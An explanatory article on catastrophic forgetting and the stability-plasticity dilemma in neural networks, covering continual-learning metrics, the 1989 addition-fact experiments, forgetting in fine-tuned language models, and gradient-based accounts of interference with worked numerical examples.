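# Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity dilemma in continual learning

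## Learning from a changing stream of data: terms and measures

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt and severe loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when the network trains on new data. Older texts call it catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and it remains a central obstacle to continual learning, which means learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes, without retraining from scratch each time. If useful new data arrive after a long and expensive training run, a developer cannot train the network on the new data alone without risking catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) observe in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend instead to periodically retrain the network from scratch on old and new data together.

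Stability is the ability to keep earlier abilities while learning new ones, and plasticity is the ability to go on learning new things. Having both is difficult because the changes that serve new learning can damage old learning. Researchers call this difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name to work from 1980 and gives the example that people can learn a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting their family's faces. Machine-learning papers often credit a 1987 article by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg instead. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, had already described how a pattern-recognition system may become rigid and unable to form new categories, or may keep recoding the categories it has. They worried mostly about irrelevant input wearing away what a system had learned. The term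 is now used more broadly, since useful new data can do the same damage.

### Gradient descent and the fixed distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, the network multiplies and adds the pixel values through several layers of weights to produce ten probabilities, one for each digit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how bad these outputs are. A common loss for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

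Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a handful of examples, computes the average loss on them, and then computes for every weight how steeply that loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. The list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a short way against its own slope:

w ← w − η × g

Here w is the weight, g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

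A few examples give only a rough estimate of the slope computed from all the data. The method works because the errors in these estimates cancel over many steps, but they cancel only if the examples are a representative sample of the data the network has to handle. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every example comes from the same fixed probability distribution and no draw depends on earlier ones. Pollsters call random households across the country for a similar reason, since a month of calls to one town would describe only that town. Developers usually meet the iid condition by shuffling the training data.

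A changing stream breaks the assumption that training examples are iid. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, describe a learner that sees many examples from one task before the next begins, so the data are iid only within each task. The gradient is then a good estimate for the current task but gives no information about the loss on earlier tasks. One of their experiments shows how much the order of examples matters. They made 20 tasks of 1,000 handwritten digits each, rotating the digits in each task by a different angle. When they shuffled the examples from all tasks together, a small network reached an average accuracy of 83% after one pass through the data and 89% after five. When the same kind of network learned the tasks in turn, extra passes lowered its accuracy, from 53% with one pass per task to 43% with five.

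Most work on continual learning still uses the standard optimisers, although van de Ven and colleagues note that these typically have no guarantees once the data distribution changes. Shuffling the data does not fully prevent forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that networks forget some of what they have learned even when the data are iid and the task does not change. Abrupt, severe forgetting, however, is associated with a changing stream.

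### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the digit example, nobody supplies the right answers. An agent, such as the program that steers a robot, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward over time.

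There are two usual ways to add up reward over time. The discounted return from a given moment is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes next and counts 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. The average reward is the total reward divided by the number of steps, as that number grows without limit, so a distant reward weighs as much as a near one. Suppose that one policy earns 5 at once and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing for 100 steps and then 1 at every step for ever. At γ = 0.9 the impatient policy has a return of 5 and the patient one a return of about 0.0003. At γ = 0.99 the patient policy's return rises to about 37. By average reward the patient policy wins whatever the discount, with 1 against 0.

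An episodic environment comes in separate rounds that end and start afresh, like games of chess. A continuing environment never resets, like an electricity grid that a controller must keep in balance. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a policy in the episodic case as the expected reward up to the last step of the round, and in the continuing case as the expected discounted return with no last step. The continuing objective therefore also includes rewards that come after a round would have ended. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) explains that leaving out later rounds does no harm as long as all rounds come from one stationary distribution, because a single round is then a fair sample of the rest.

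Reinforcement learning data is usually not iid, even when the environment never changes. Each state leads to the next, so consecutive examples tend to be similar, and changes to the policy alter which states the agent visits.

### Tasks and the three incremental settings

In continual learning, a task is a stretch of the stream, or a recurring condition in it, within which the data distribution stays the same. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this means that the rules producing the next state and the reward stay fixed. Khetarpal and colleagues also describe another view, in which the environment's rules never change and the task is a part of the state that the agent cannot observe. On that view, a delivery robot in its first winter is still in the environment it met in summer, and the season is part of the state that its sensors do not detect.

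Tasks may change suddenly or gradually. Experimenters often prefer sudden changes, which they can create by splitting an existing dataset. A popular example is Split MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. In a "task-free" version, the probability of each digit changes gradually, with no boundaries between tasks.

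The same stream can pose different problems, depending on what the network must infer at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning*.

In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task an example belongs to. Learning the piano and later the violin is similar, because the player can see which instrument is there. On Split MNIST, the network is told that the digit is, for example, either a 0 or a 1, and only has to choose between them. Each task can have its own output layer or even its own network. Separate networks prevent forgetting entirely. The remaining difficulty is to share what the tasks have in common while limiting memory and computation.

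In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same while the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in dry weather is then trained in snow. The network is not given the domain of each example and does not need to infer it, since the possible answers are the same in every domain. On Split MNIST, the task is to classify each digit as even or odd.

In class-incremental learning, the network must distinguish a growing number of classes, including classes that never appeared together in training. If it learns cats and dogs first and then cows and horses, it must also be able to tell a cat from a cow. On Split MNIST, it must choose among all ten digits, so a random guess is right 10% of the time, compared with 50% in the other settings.

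A reader comparing published accuracies therefore has to know the setting. Some papers call it "multi-head" if the task is known at test time and "single-head" if it is not. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how much knowing the task can help with an extreme case in which every task contains a single class, so that knowing the task would mean knowing the answer.

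### Accuracy, forgetting and transfer

To measure forgetting, an experimenter tests the network on the tasks after each stage of training and enters the results in a grid. Suppose that a network trains on tasks A, B and C in turn, with these results in percent:

| Stage of training | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 95 | | |
| After B | 60 | 94 | |
| After C | 40 | 70 | 93 |

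Average accuracy is the mean accuracy over the tasks trained on so far. In the last row it is (40 + 70 + 93) / 3 = 67.7%, down from 77% after task B.

Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting on a task as the network's best earlier accuracy on it minus its current accuracy. For task A this is 95 − 40 = 55 points, and for task B it is 94 − 70 = 24 points. The mean is 39.5 points, which excludes task C because no training has followed it.

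Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network failed to learn tasks or forgot them. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second with one that scores 100% and then 0%. Both average 50%, but the first network has no stability and the second has no plasticity. The diagonal of the grid distinguishes them because it holds the accuracy on each task immediately after the network trained on it. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses the mean of the diagonal as a measure called learning accuracy. The network in the table has a learning accuracy of 94%, so it learned each new task well and then forgot much of it.

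Even a network with high accuracies on the diagonal may have learned new tasks less well than it could have. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence. They train a reference network on all the data so far together, then subtract the sequentially trained network's accuracy on the newest task from the reference network's. If the reference network scored 96% on C, the intransigence at that stage would be 3 points.

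Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute it by subtracting the accuracy just after training on each earlier task from the final accuracy on that task, then taking the mean. In the table, the differences are −55 for A and −24 for B, so backward transfer is −39.5. This is the forgetting figure with its sign reversed, but the two measures can differ. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after training on each of four tasks in turn. Backward transfer is −0.2, the change from 0.7 to 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8, reached after training on the second task.

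With K tasks, average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus (K − 1)/K times backward transfer; in the table, 94 − (2/3 × 39.5) = 67.7. For the network trained on the rotated-digit tasks in turn, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a backward transfer of −0.08 with one pass per task and −0.40 with five. Given the average accuracies of 0.53 and 0.43, learning accuracy must have risen from about 0.61 to about 0.81. With longer training the network learned each task better, but it forgot so much more that its average accuracy fell.

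Backward transfer is a signed average, so gains can cancel losses. If A fell by 20 points while B rose by 20, the result would be zero. *Forgetting is Everywhere* criticizes common metrics for combining improvements and losses in old abilities. Pan and colleagues set negative forgetting scores to zero before averaging, which stops gains from cancelling losses but also leaves improvements out of the result.

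Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on later tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it as the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network, averaged over every task after the first. The table doesn't include the accuracies needed to calculate this, because its cells above the diagonal are empty. If those cells showed 16% on B after training on A, and 14% on C after training on B, and an untrained network scored 10% on each, forward transfer would be the mean of 6 and 4, or 5 percentage points.

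Reinforcement-learning studies often define forward transfer differently. Pan and colleagues take the average height of the learning curve during training on a task, subtract that of an agent that learned the task alone, and divide by the room the lone agent left for improvement. If the continual learner scores 0.8 and the lone agent 0.6, the result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. *ARROW* (2026), which tests a replay method for agents, divides by the lone agent's own score, which gives 0.33 in the same example, so forward-transfer figures are comparable only if they use the same formula. Where tasks have nothing in common, *ARROW* treats zero as the best one can expect and a negative value as a sign that old learning is hindering new learning.

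A grid with one row per task does not show a collapse in performance that happens during a task and recovers before its end. *ARROW* therefore also records the lowest score that each earlier task reaches at any test after the agent has learned it, and averages these minima. Accuracy also cannot show further decline once a network gets every example of a class wrong, because it is zero whether the network ranks the right class second or fiftieth. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) examined 31 observations, from an experiment on a dataset of 100 kinds of image, in which accuracy on a class was exactly 0%. Measures that use the network's output probabilities, such as how far the right class had dropped in its ranking, still varied widely among them.

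None of these measures accounts for the resources a method uses. A developer who kept all the old data and retrained on everything, or who built a separate network for every task, could score well on average accuracy and forgetting, but memory and computation would grow with each new task. Studies therefore also report model size, the number of stored examples, computing time or the amount of experience an agent needs, though Pan and colleagues find no single standard measure of resource use in continual reinforcement learning.

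## What the early experiments found, and what language models show now

### Addition facts and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 experiments addressed whether neural networks could model human memory. In one, a network learned simple sums in roughly the order a child might. It trained first on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9), then on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 through 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 through 9 + 2).

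Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network to check the result, and they describe its layout in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units between input and output, and 24 output units. Each unit is a single number that the network receives or computes. Each of the two digits had twelve input units, and the arithmetical operation had the other four. A digit switched on three neighbouring units of its twelve, so consecutive digits shared two. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were therefore nearly the same, although the answers differ. An answer counted as right if the output was closer to the pattern for the correct number than to any other number's pattern.

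The network trained on the ones until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. It then trained on the twos. Its accuracy on the ones fell to 57% after one pass through the twos, 30% after two, 20% after five, 1% after ten and 0% after fifteen. Performance dropped at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. A network of the same design learned all the sums of the digits 1 to 9 when the problems came in random order, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the forgetting.

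People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned the same syllables with different adjectives. Once their recall of the second list stopped improving, they could still recall more than half of the first.

McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent problem. One part of the input represented the syllable and another indicated the list, so every input had one correct answer. When the network trained on both lists together, it learned all the pairs. When it trained on one list and then the other, it lost practically the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right. When tested on the first list, it tended to produce something resembling the answer from the second.

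McCloskey and Cohen tried several ways to prevent this. They changed the number of hidden units, the learning rate, and the target outputs (from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1). They also froze some of the weights, and they kept training the network on the first list long after it had mastered the pairs. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level. Other researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but McCloskey and Cohen remarked that descriptions of the problem often made it sound mild or easy to avoid.

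Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same weakness with a different kind of test, recognition, in which a person studies a series of items and must then tell them apart from unstudied ones. Ratcliff's networks learned to reproduce each studied pattern at their output, so a close copy could indicate that an item was old. They quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones, and a single round of new learning did significant damage. Extra hidden units did not help. Items learned in groups survived better than items learned singly, but the losses were still large.

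Ratcliff also found a problem less related to forgetting. With further learning, the networks either got worse at telling studied items from new ones or got better and then worse, whereas people improve. One possible reason is that a network that has learned to copy enough patterns can copy almost any pattern, including ones it was not trained on, so a good copy no longer shows that an item is old. Ratcliff tried several variants of the model, including one that started with some knowledge and one with a context signal, but none solved either problem.

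### Relearning as a test of memory

A network that gives wrong answers may still have traces of the old learning in its weights. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed a way to detect such traces in human memory. If someone relearns forgotten material faster than they learn comparable new material, some of the old learning must have survived. This difference in speed is called savings.

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this test to the addition network. They used 16 ones and 16 twos, leaving out the problems that would have appeared in both sets, and trained the network for 40 passes on each set in turn. Performance on the ones collapsed, as it had for McCloskey and Cohen. The average number correct fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They then trained the network on a mixture of ones and threes. A control network trained on this mixture from the start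 learned the two sets equally easily. So if training on the twos had completely erased what the first network had learned about the ones, it should have learned the ones no faster than the threes, which were new to it.

The network's accuracy on the ones recovered from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. This is weaker evidence that the old learning survived than it seems, because the network performed about as well on the threes over those first five passes. Savings appeared only over the first 25 passes, when the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones, so some of the old learning had survived.

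Hetherington and Seidenberg saw a similar effect in a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. Twenty rounds of training on PINT made its pronunciation of TINT worse, since the words are spelled alike but don't rhyme. Two rounds on TINT then brought the error below its original level.

Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the collapse was largely due to how McCloskey and Cohen had arranged the training. Schoolchildren start on the twos before they have finished with the ones, and their practice sheets mix old problems with new ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg imitated this by phasing sets of 13 problems in and out over five stages, with no ones in the last. Thirty-five passes after the network had last trained on the ones, it still got 91% of them right. The result shows that catastrophic forgetting depends on training in strict blocks. It answers the original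 worry about models of human memory less well, because people can keep much of what they learned without this kind of review. Hetherington and Seidenberg stressed that a few small simulations, including theirs, could not settle the matter.

Savings became a standard measure of forgetting. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's short report on a 1993 workshop, describes it as the time a network takes to relearn the original data and notes that all the speakers used it. By this measure, earlier training on plenty of similar material could almost eliminate interference. But later work showed that forgetting isn't always as shallow as it was in the addition network, and most researchers came to report both savings and plain accuracy.

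Experiments on rats illustrate an absence of savings, where earlier learning does not speed up relearning. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Returning to 40 seconds took as long as the earlier switch to 8, as though the rats had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly.

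### How much language models lose

A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very broad collection of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as medical questions. Fine-tuning on one set after another is a modern counterpart of learning the ones and then the twos.

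*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measured the resulting losses in Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The paper proposes a method for choosing training examples and compares it with a baseline that doesn't use the method. After the baseline model trained on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, its accuracy on the math word problems of GSM8K fell by 32.5 percentage points, from about 77% to 44.1%.

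In the Qwen3 experiment, the baseline's backward transfer over the whole sequence was −18.5%, but the damage was uneven. Later tasks caused losses on earlier ones that added up to 37.1 points, and 32.5 of those came from the step from mathematics to medicine. With the paper's selection method, the loss at that step was 2.5 points, so medical training does not have to do this much harm to mathematics. Most of the baseline's loss came from this one change of subject, whereas *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes forgetting in sequential fine-tuning as something that each new update compounds.

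Other kinds of model can lose more. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model that handles images and text on one medical dataset, Harvard-FairVLMed, and then on another, PathVQA. With ordinary low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that train while the original weights stay fixed, performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%. Both papers use such figures to motivate their own remedies, and a remedy looks more effective on a sequence of tasks that causes severe forgetting. The figures are therefore better evidence of how severe forgetting can be than of how severe it usually is.

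A single round of fine-tuning can also weaken an ability, even when the new data are not meant to replace it. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), the seven-billion-weight model Qwen-2-7B scored 46.2% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, before fine-tuning on the paper's own dataset, and 39.7% afterwards. The net loss of 6.5 points understates the forgetting, because 9.1% of the test problems went from right to wrong, and about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. On GSM8K, 2.5% of the problems went from right to wrong.

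None of these losses is as complete as that of the addition network, which ended up with no right answers. Losses can also occur in areas that developers don't think to test. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) cites previous research showing that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

### Hidden and erased knowledge

*Synthesis by Design* hypothesizes that fine-tuning made Qwen-2-7B worse at retrieving its mathematical knowledge but did not remove that knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model tended to write longer answers that drew on background knowledge. Other researchers have tested the retrieval hypothesis more directly.

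In 2023, Kotha and colleagues showed that a different prompt could restore abilities that a language model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. For example, translating the request into another language could restore an ability by making the request less like the fine-tuning data. A model that had lost a skill outright would not recover it because of a change in wording. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting, much as in the savings test, and they called such cases spurious forgetting.

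Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which a model recovered old knowledge without seeing the old examples again. They pretrained a transformer, the network behind current language models, on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, with facts such as home town and employer. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new people's facts came from the same range as those of both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the new facts resembled only those of group B, recall of B held up fairly well, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall of A partly recovered as training continued, then declined again, slowly and for good.

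To explain this sequence, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that associates a key, standing for a person, with a value, standing for the answer. Each key is a list of numbers of the form

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

where μ is the same for every person, e is specific to one person, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on a new fact also moves the network's internal representation of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The personal parts of the keys hardly overlap, so the overlap is close to α. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, the steps push in the same direction and all the old representations move together.

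The network seems to retain most of the old facts, but a shift in its scores hides them. For example, the network might score the right answer to an old question at 6, the best wrong answer in the same half of the vocabulary at 4, and the best answer in the other half at 3. If the common shift adds 5 to every answer in the other half, the best answer there wins with 8. The right answer still beats its rivals in its own half by 6 to 4, and subtracting the 5 makes it win overall again. Even at the lowest point of the collapse in the small network, the right answers for most group A facts still ranked first within their own half.

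The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each internal representation to a fixed length, so a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Early in fine-tuning, this doesn't harm the new facts, because the parts that distinguish them still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it, which also makes the old facts readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization, the old facts never recovered.

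Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact continue to accumulate and cause the slow final decline. Reversing the common shift does not repair them. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Without that intervention, recall recovered only when the names of the new people gave no clue to the answers. Developers therefore can't count on continued training to restore lost knowledge.

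Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar gap between losing a behaviour and losing the knowledge behind it. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, through four levels. In one version, every symbol had six equivalent expansions, and they fine-tuned the model on text that used only three of them. This is a little like training a model on both British and American spelling and then showing it only American text. The model already knew every rule used in the fine-tuning text, so it had nothing new to learn.

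Before fine-tuning, the deleted expansions made up about half of the expansions the model generated, and their share soon fell to nearly zero. The lowest level of the grammar changed first. The time a level took to change was proportional to k^(n/2), where k is the number of expansions kept and n is the level's number, so with three expansions kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

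The model could still interpret the deleted expansions after it had stopped producing them. Luo and colleagues compared its internal representations of texts that differed only in whether a symbol used a kept or a deleted expansion, and found them almost identical. When deleted expansions appeared earlier in a text, the model still predicted the rest nearly as well as possible. This ability began to fail only after fine-tuning had continued for orders of magnitude longer.

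Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation in the training steps, which gradually moves the weights away from where pretraining left them. The time before the model stops producing the deleted expansions is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before it stops understanding them is inversely proportional to the square of that rate. Palit and colleagues found erosion while a model was learning new facts, but in Luo and colleagues' experiment the old knowledge eventually wore away even though nothing new was competing with it. Luo and colleagues also found a similar gap between the two kinds of forgetting in a model they pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

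Most of this evidence comes from invented biographies and an artificial grammar, where the experimenters know exactly what the model learned. The 32.5-point fall in Qwen3's mathematics score was reported without a comparable test, so it remains unclear how much of that ability the medical training erased. The distinction also matters when a developer wants a model to forget something. Luo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may stop a model from producing unwanted text without removing the underlying representations.

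## How training on new data damages old knowledge

The addition network in the 1989 experiments computed every sum with the same weights, so adjusting a weight to correct its answer to 2 + 5 also changed its answer to 1 + 5. Sharing weights is useful because what a network learns from one example carries over to similar ones, including examples it never saw in training. This carry-over is called interference when an update made for one input or task worsens performance on another.

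### The old task's loss after an update

Suppose that a network has learned task A, and that training on task B then changes one of its weights by an amount Δ. For a small change, calculus gives the approximate change in the loss on A:

g × Δ + ½ × h × Δ²

Here g is the slope of A's loss with respect to the weight, and h is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes as the weight moves. With g = 2, h = 4 and a weight change of Δ = 0.1, the slope term adds 0.2 and the curvature term adds 0.02, so A's loss rises by about 0.22.

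A network with many weights has a slope for each weight and a curvature for each pair of weights. The change in A's loss is then approximately

g_A · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_A Δ

The product g_A · Δ multiplies the change in each weight by A's slope for that weight and adds up the results. H_A, the Hessian, is the table of curvatures. The curvature term multiplies each entry in the table by the changes in the two weights it corresponds to, adds up the results and halves the total.

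For one gradient descent step on B, Δ = −η g_B, and the slope term becomes −η (g_A · g_B). This term lowers A's loss when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so that their dot product is positive, and raises it when the dot product is negative. An update for new data can therefore help or harm a task that the network has only partly learned.

Once the network has solved task A, its weights are at a minimum of A's loss, where all the slopes are zero. The damage from a small change made for task B therefore depends on the curvature of A's loss. Because the curvature term cannot be negative at a minimum, such a change can at best leave A's loss where it was. The damage grows with the square of the change, so moving the weights twice as far in the same direction does about four times the harm. Direction matters too, since a small change can do a lot of damage where A's loss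 is sharply curved, and even a large change does none in a direction where the loss is flat.

Extra training does little to protect old knowledge. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, notes that a network trained on an association for 1,000 cycles forgets it as quickly as one trained for 100. This is partly because, once the slopes of the error surface are close to zero, further training barely moves the weights, so it does little to change the curvature around them.

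Ordinary convergence guarantees don't protect old knowledge. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) points out that they limit the distance between the weights and the current task's optimum, while how much a past task is forgotten depends on the distance between the weights and the past task's optimum.

The approximation is reliable only near the old weights, because the curvature can change further away. Kolen and Pollack showed in 1990 that tiny changes to the starting weights of a nine-weight network could greatly alter how long it took to train. If small changes can matter that much, a network may lose an ability more abruptly than we would predict from the curvature at its old weights.

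### An example with two weights

Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. The model's prediction is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and its loss is half the squared error, where the error is the prediction minus the target. Tasks A and B each have one example with target 1, but the input is (1, 1) for task A and (1, 0) for task B. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input.

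Both weights start at 0. On task A, the initial error is −1 and both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises the two weights equally until they add up to 1, at (0.5, 0.5). The model then predicts 0.5 on task B, which is too low. Because the second input is 0 in task B, only w1 has a nonzero gradient, and training raises it to 1. The weights (1, 0.5) solve B, but the prediction for A is now 1.5, and A's loss has risen from 0 to ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

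The curvature formula gives the same answer. In this model, the curvature for a pair of weights is the product of their inputs, so every curvature for task A is 1 and the damage is

½ × (Δ1 + Δ2)²

Training on B changed the weights by (0.5, 0), which gives 0.125. The result is exact here because the loss of a linear model has no higher-order terms.

A longer move of (0.5, −0.5) would have taken the weights to (1, 0), which solve both tasks, so the model had enough capacity for both. Gradient descent did not find these weights because the second input is always 0 in task B. The gradient for w2 was therefore also 0, and the weight stayed where training on A had left it.

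The order of the tasks also matters. Training on B first would take the weights from (0, 0) straight to (1, 0), which also solves A. While A is unsolved, its slopes agree with B's, so each step for B helps with A. After the model has solved A, the same kind of step makes the model worse at A.

Returning to the tasks in turn gradually repairs the damage:

| Stage of training | w1 | w2 | Loss on A | Loss on B |
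|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| After B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| After A again | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.031 |
| After B again | 1 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0 |

Each further round cuts A's loss after training on B to a quarter of its previous value, and the weights approach (1, 0).

### Overlapping representations

The two tasks interfere because both use the first input. If the model makes an error e on task B, one step of gradient descent on B changes its prediction for A by

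−η × e × (x_A · x_B)

where x_A · x_B multiplies the two inputs position by position and adds the results. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If it were 0, training on B would leave the prediction for A alone.

In a network with hidden units, the same formula holds for the last layer of weights, except that the activations of the hidden units (the numbers they compute) replace the inputs. The pattern of activations an input produces is its representation. Training on new data therefore interferes with old knowledge in this layer only if the network makes errors on the new data and the new and old representations overlap. French reported at the 1993 workshop that forgetting is worst when the overlap is high and the output error is large.

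In the 1991 paper, French argued that catastrophic forgetting results directly from overlap between representations. A look-up table has no overlap, so a new entry never disturbs an old one, but it cannot generalize to inputs it does not contain. A network that spreads every representation over all its hidden units can generalize well, but it forgets. French proposed a compromise, the semi-distributed representation, in which a few units are highly active and the rest are nearly inactive, so two representations are less likely to share active units.

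French measured the overlap of two representations by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3.

French devised activation sharpening to reduce overlap. For each training example, the algorithm finds the most active hidden units, moves their activations a fraction α of the way towards 1 and moves all the others the same fraction towards 0. With α = 0.2 and one unit to sharpen, activations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.68, 0.40 and 0.32. The algorithm treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error, adjusts the input-to-hidden weights to reduce it, and then performs an ordinary training step. Sharpening protects old knowledge because a training step makes only small changes to the weights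 leading out of a nearly inactive unit.

French tested sharpening on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a new one, after which it did very badly on one of the original eleven. A standard network needed 330 cycles on average to relearn the old association. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 cycles, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. Sharpening three raised it to 175, and sharpening four or five gave no advantage over the standard network.

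French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that allows more distinct patterns than there are inputs to learn. With eight hidden units, there are 8 ways to choose one active unit and 28 ways to choose two. The network had twelve associations to learn, so the rule is consistent with the finding that two units worked best. At the 1993 workshop, French reported that sharpening was ineffective for large data sets because it left too few possible representations. French's next technique used a second network to learn a prototype for each target output and pushed the hidden representations towards these prototypes. This kept the representations well separated without confining them to a few units.

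Researchers expected sparse representations to worsen generalization. French argued in 1991 that this was inevitable, because sharpening forces the data through a bottleneck and loses information, but he had not yet measured the loss. At the workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which sharpening and similar techniques reduced interference without harming generalization. In networks whose hidden units each respond to a fixed region of inputs, however, generalization did suffer when a technique removed the overlap between those regions. Later work found that sparse codes also made networks worse at handling new examples in domains built from recombined parts, such as language. The effect on generalization therefore depends on how a method makes representations sparse and on how much the new examples depend on parts they share with old ones.

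Lewandowsky also reduced interference by changing the inputs, coding each unit as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. In the two-weight example, A's input stays (1, 1) and B's becomes (1, −1), so their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Training on A still gives (0.5, 0.5), and training on B then moves the weights to (1, 0), which solve both tasks. Recoding removes the overlap here because the two inputs agree in one position and differ in the other. Inputs that agree in most positions would still overlap.

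### Pretraining and scale

The early networks learned their few facts starting from random weights. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington showed that interference disappeared when a network first trained on a random sample of items from a highly structured domain. Hetherington's explanation, given in French's workshop report, is that prior knowledge makes the network represent new items with less overlap than an untrained network would. Pretraining can also reduce the error on new items. If the network learns the domain's regularities from the sample, new items will mostly fit what it already computes, and learning them will require only small changes to its weights.

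Neither effect helps much when a new item contradicts the regularities, as PINT did for the pronunciation network that had already learned TINT.

A larger network might also suffer less interference because it has more room to keep representations apart. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. But the representations of related tasks aren't random, and a network may use the same features for both even when it has many others available. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) analyzed linear models with far more weights than their data required and found that some forgetting remained even in the limit of extreme size. The amount depended on how similar the tasks were. At the midpoint of the paper's similarity scale, the worst-case forgetting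 was 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

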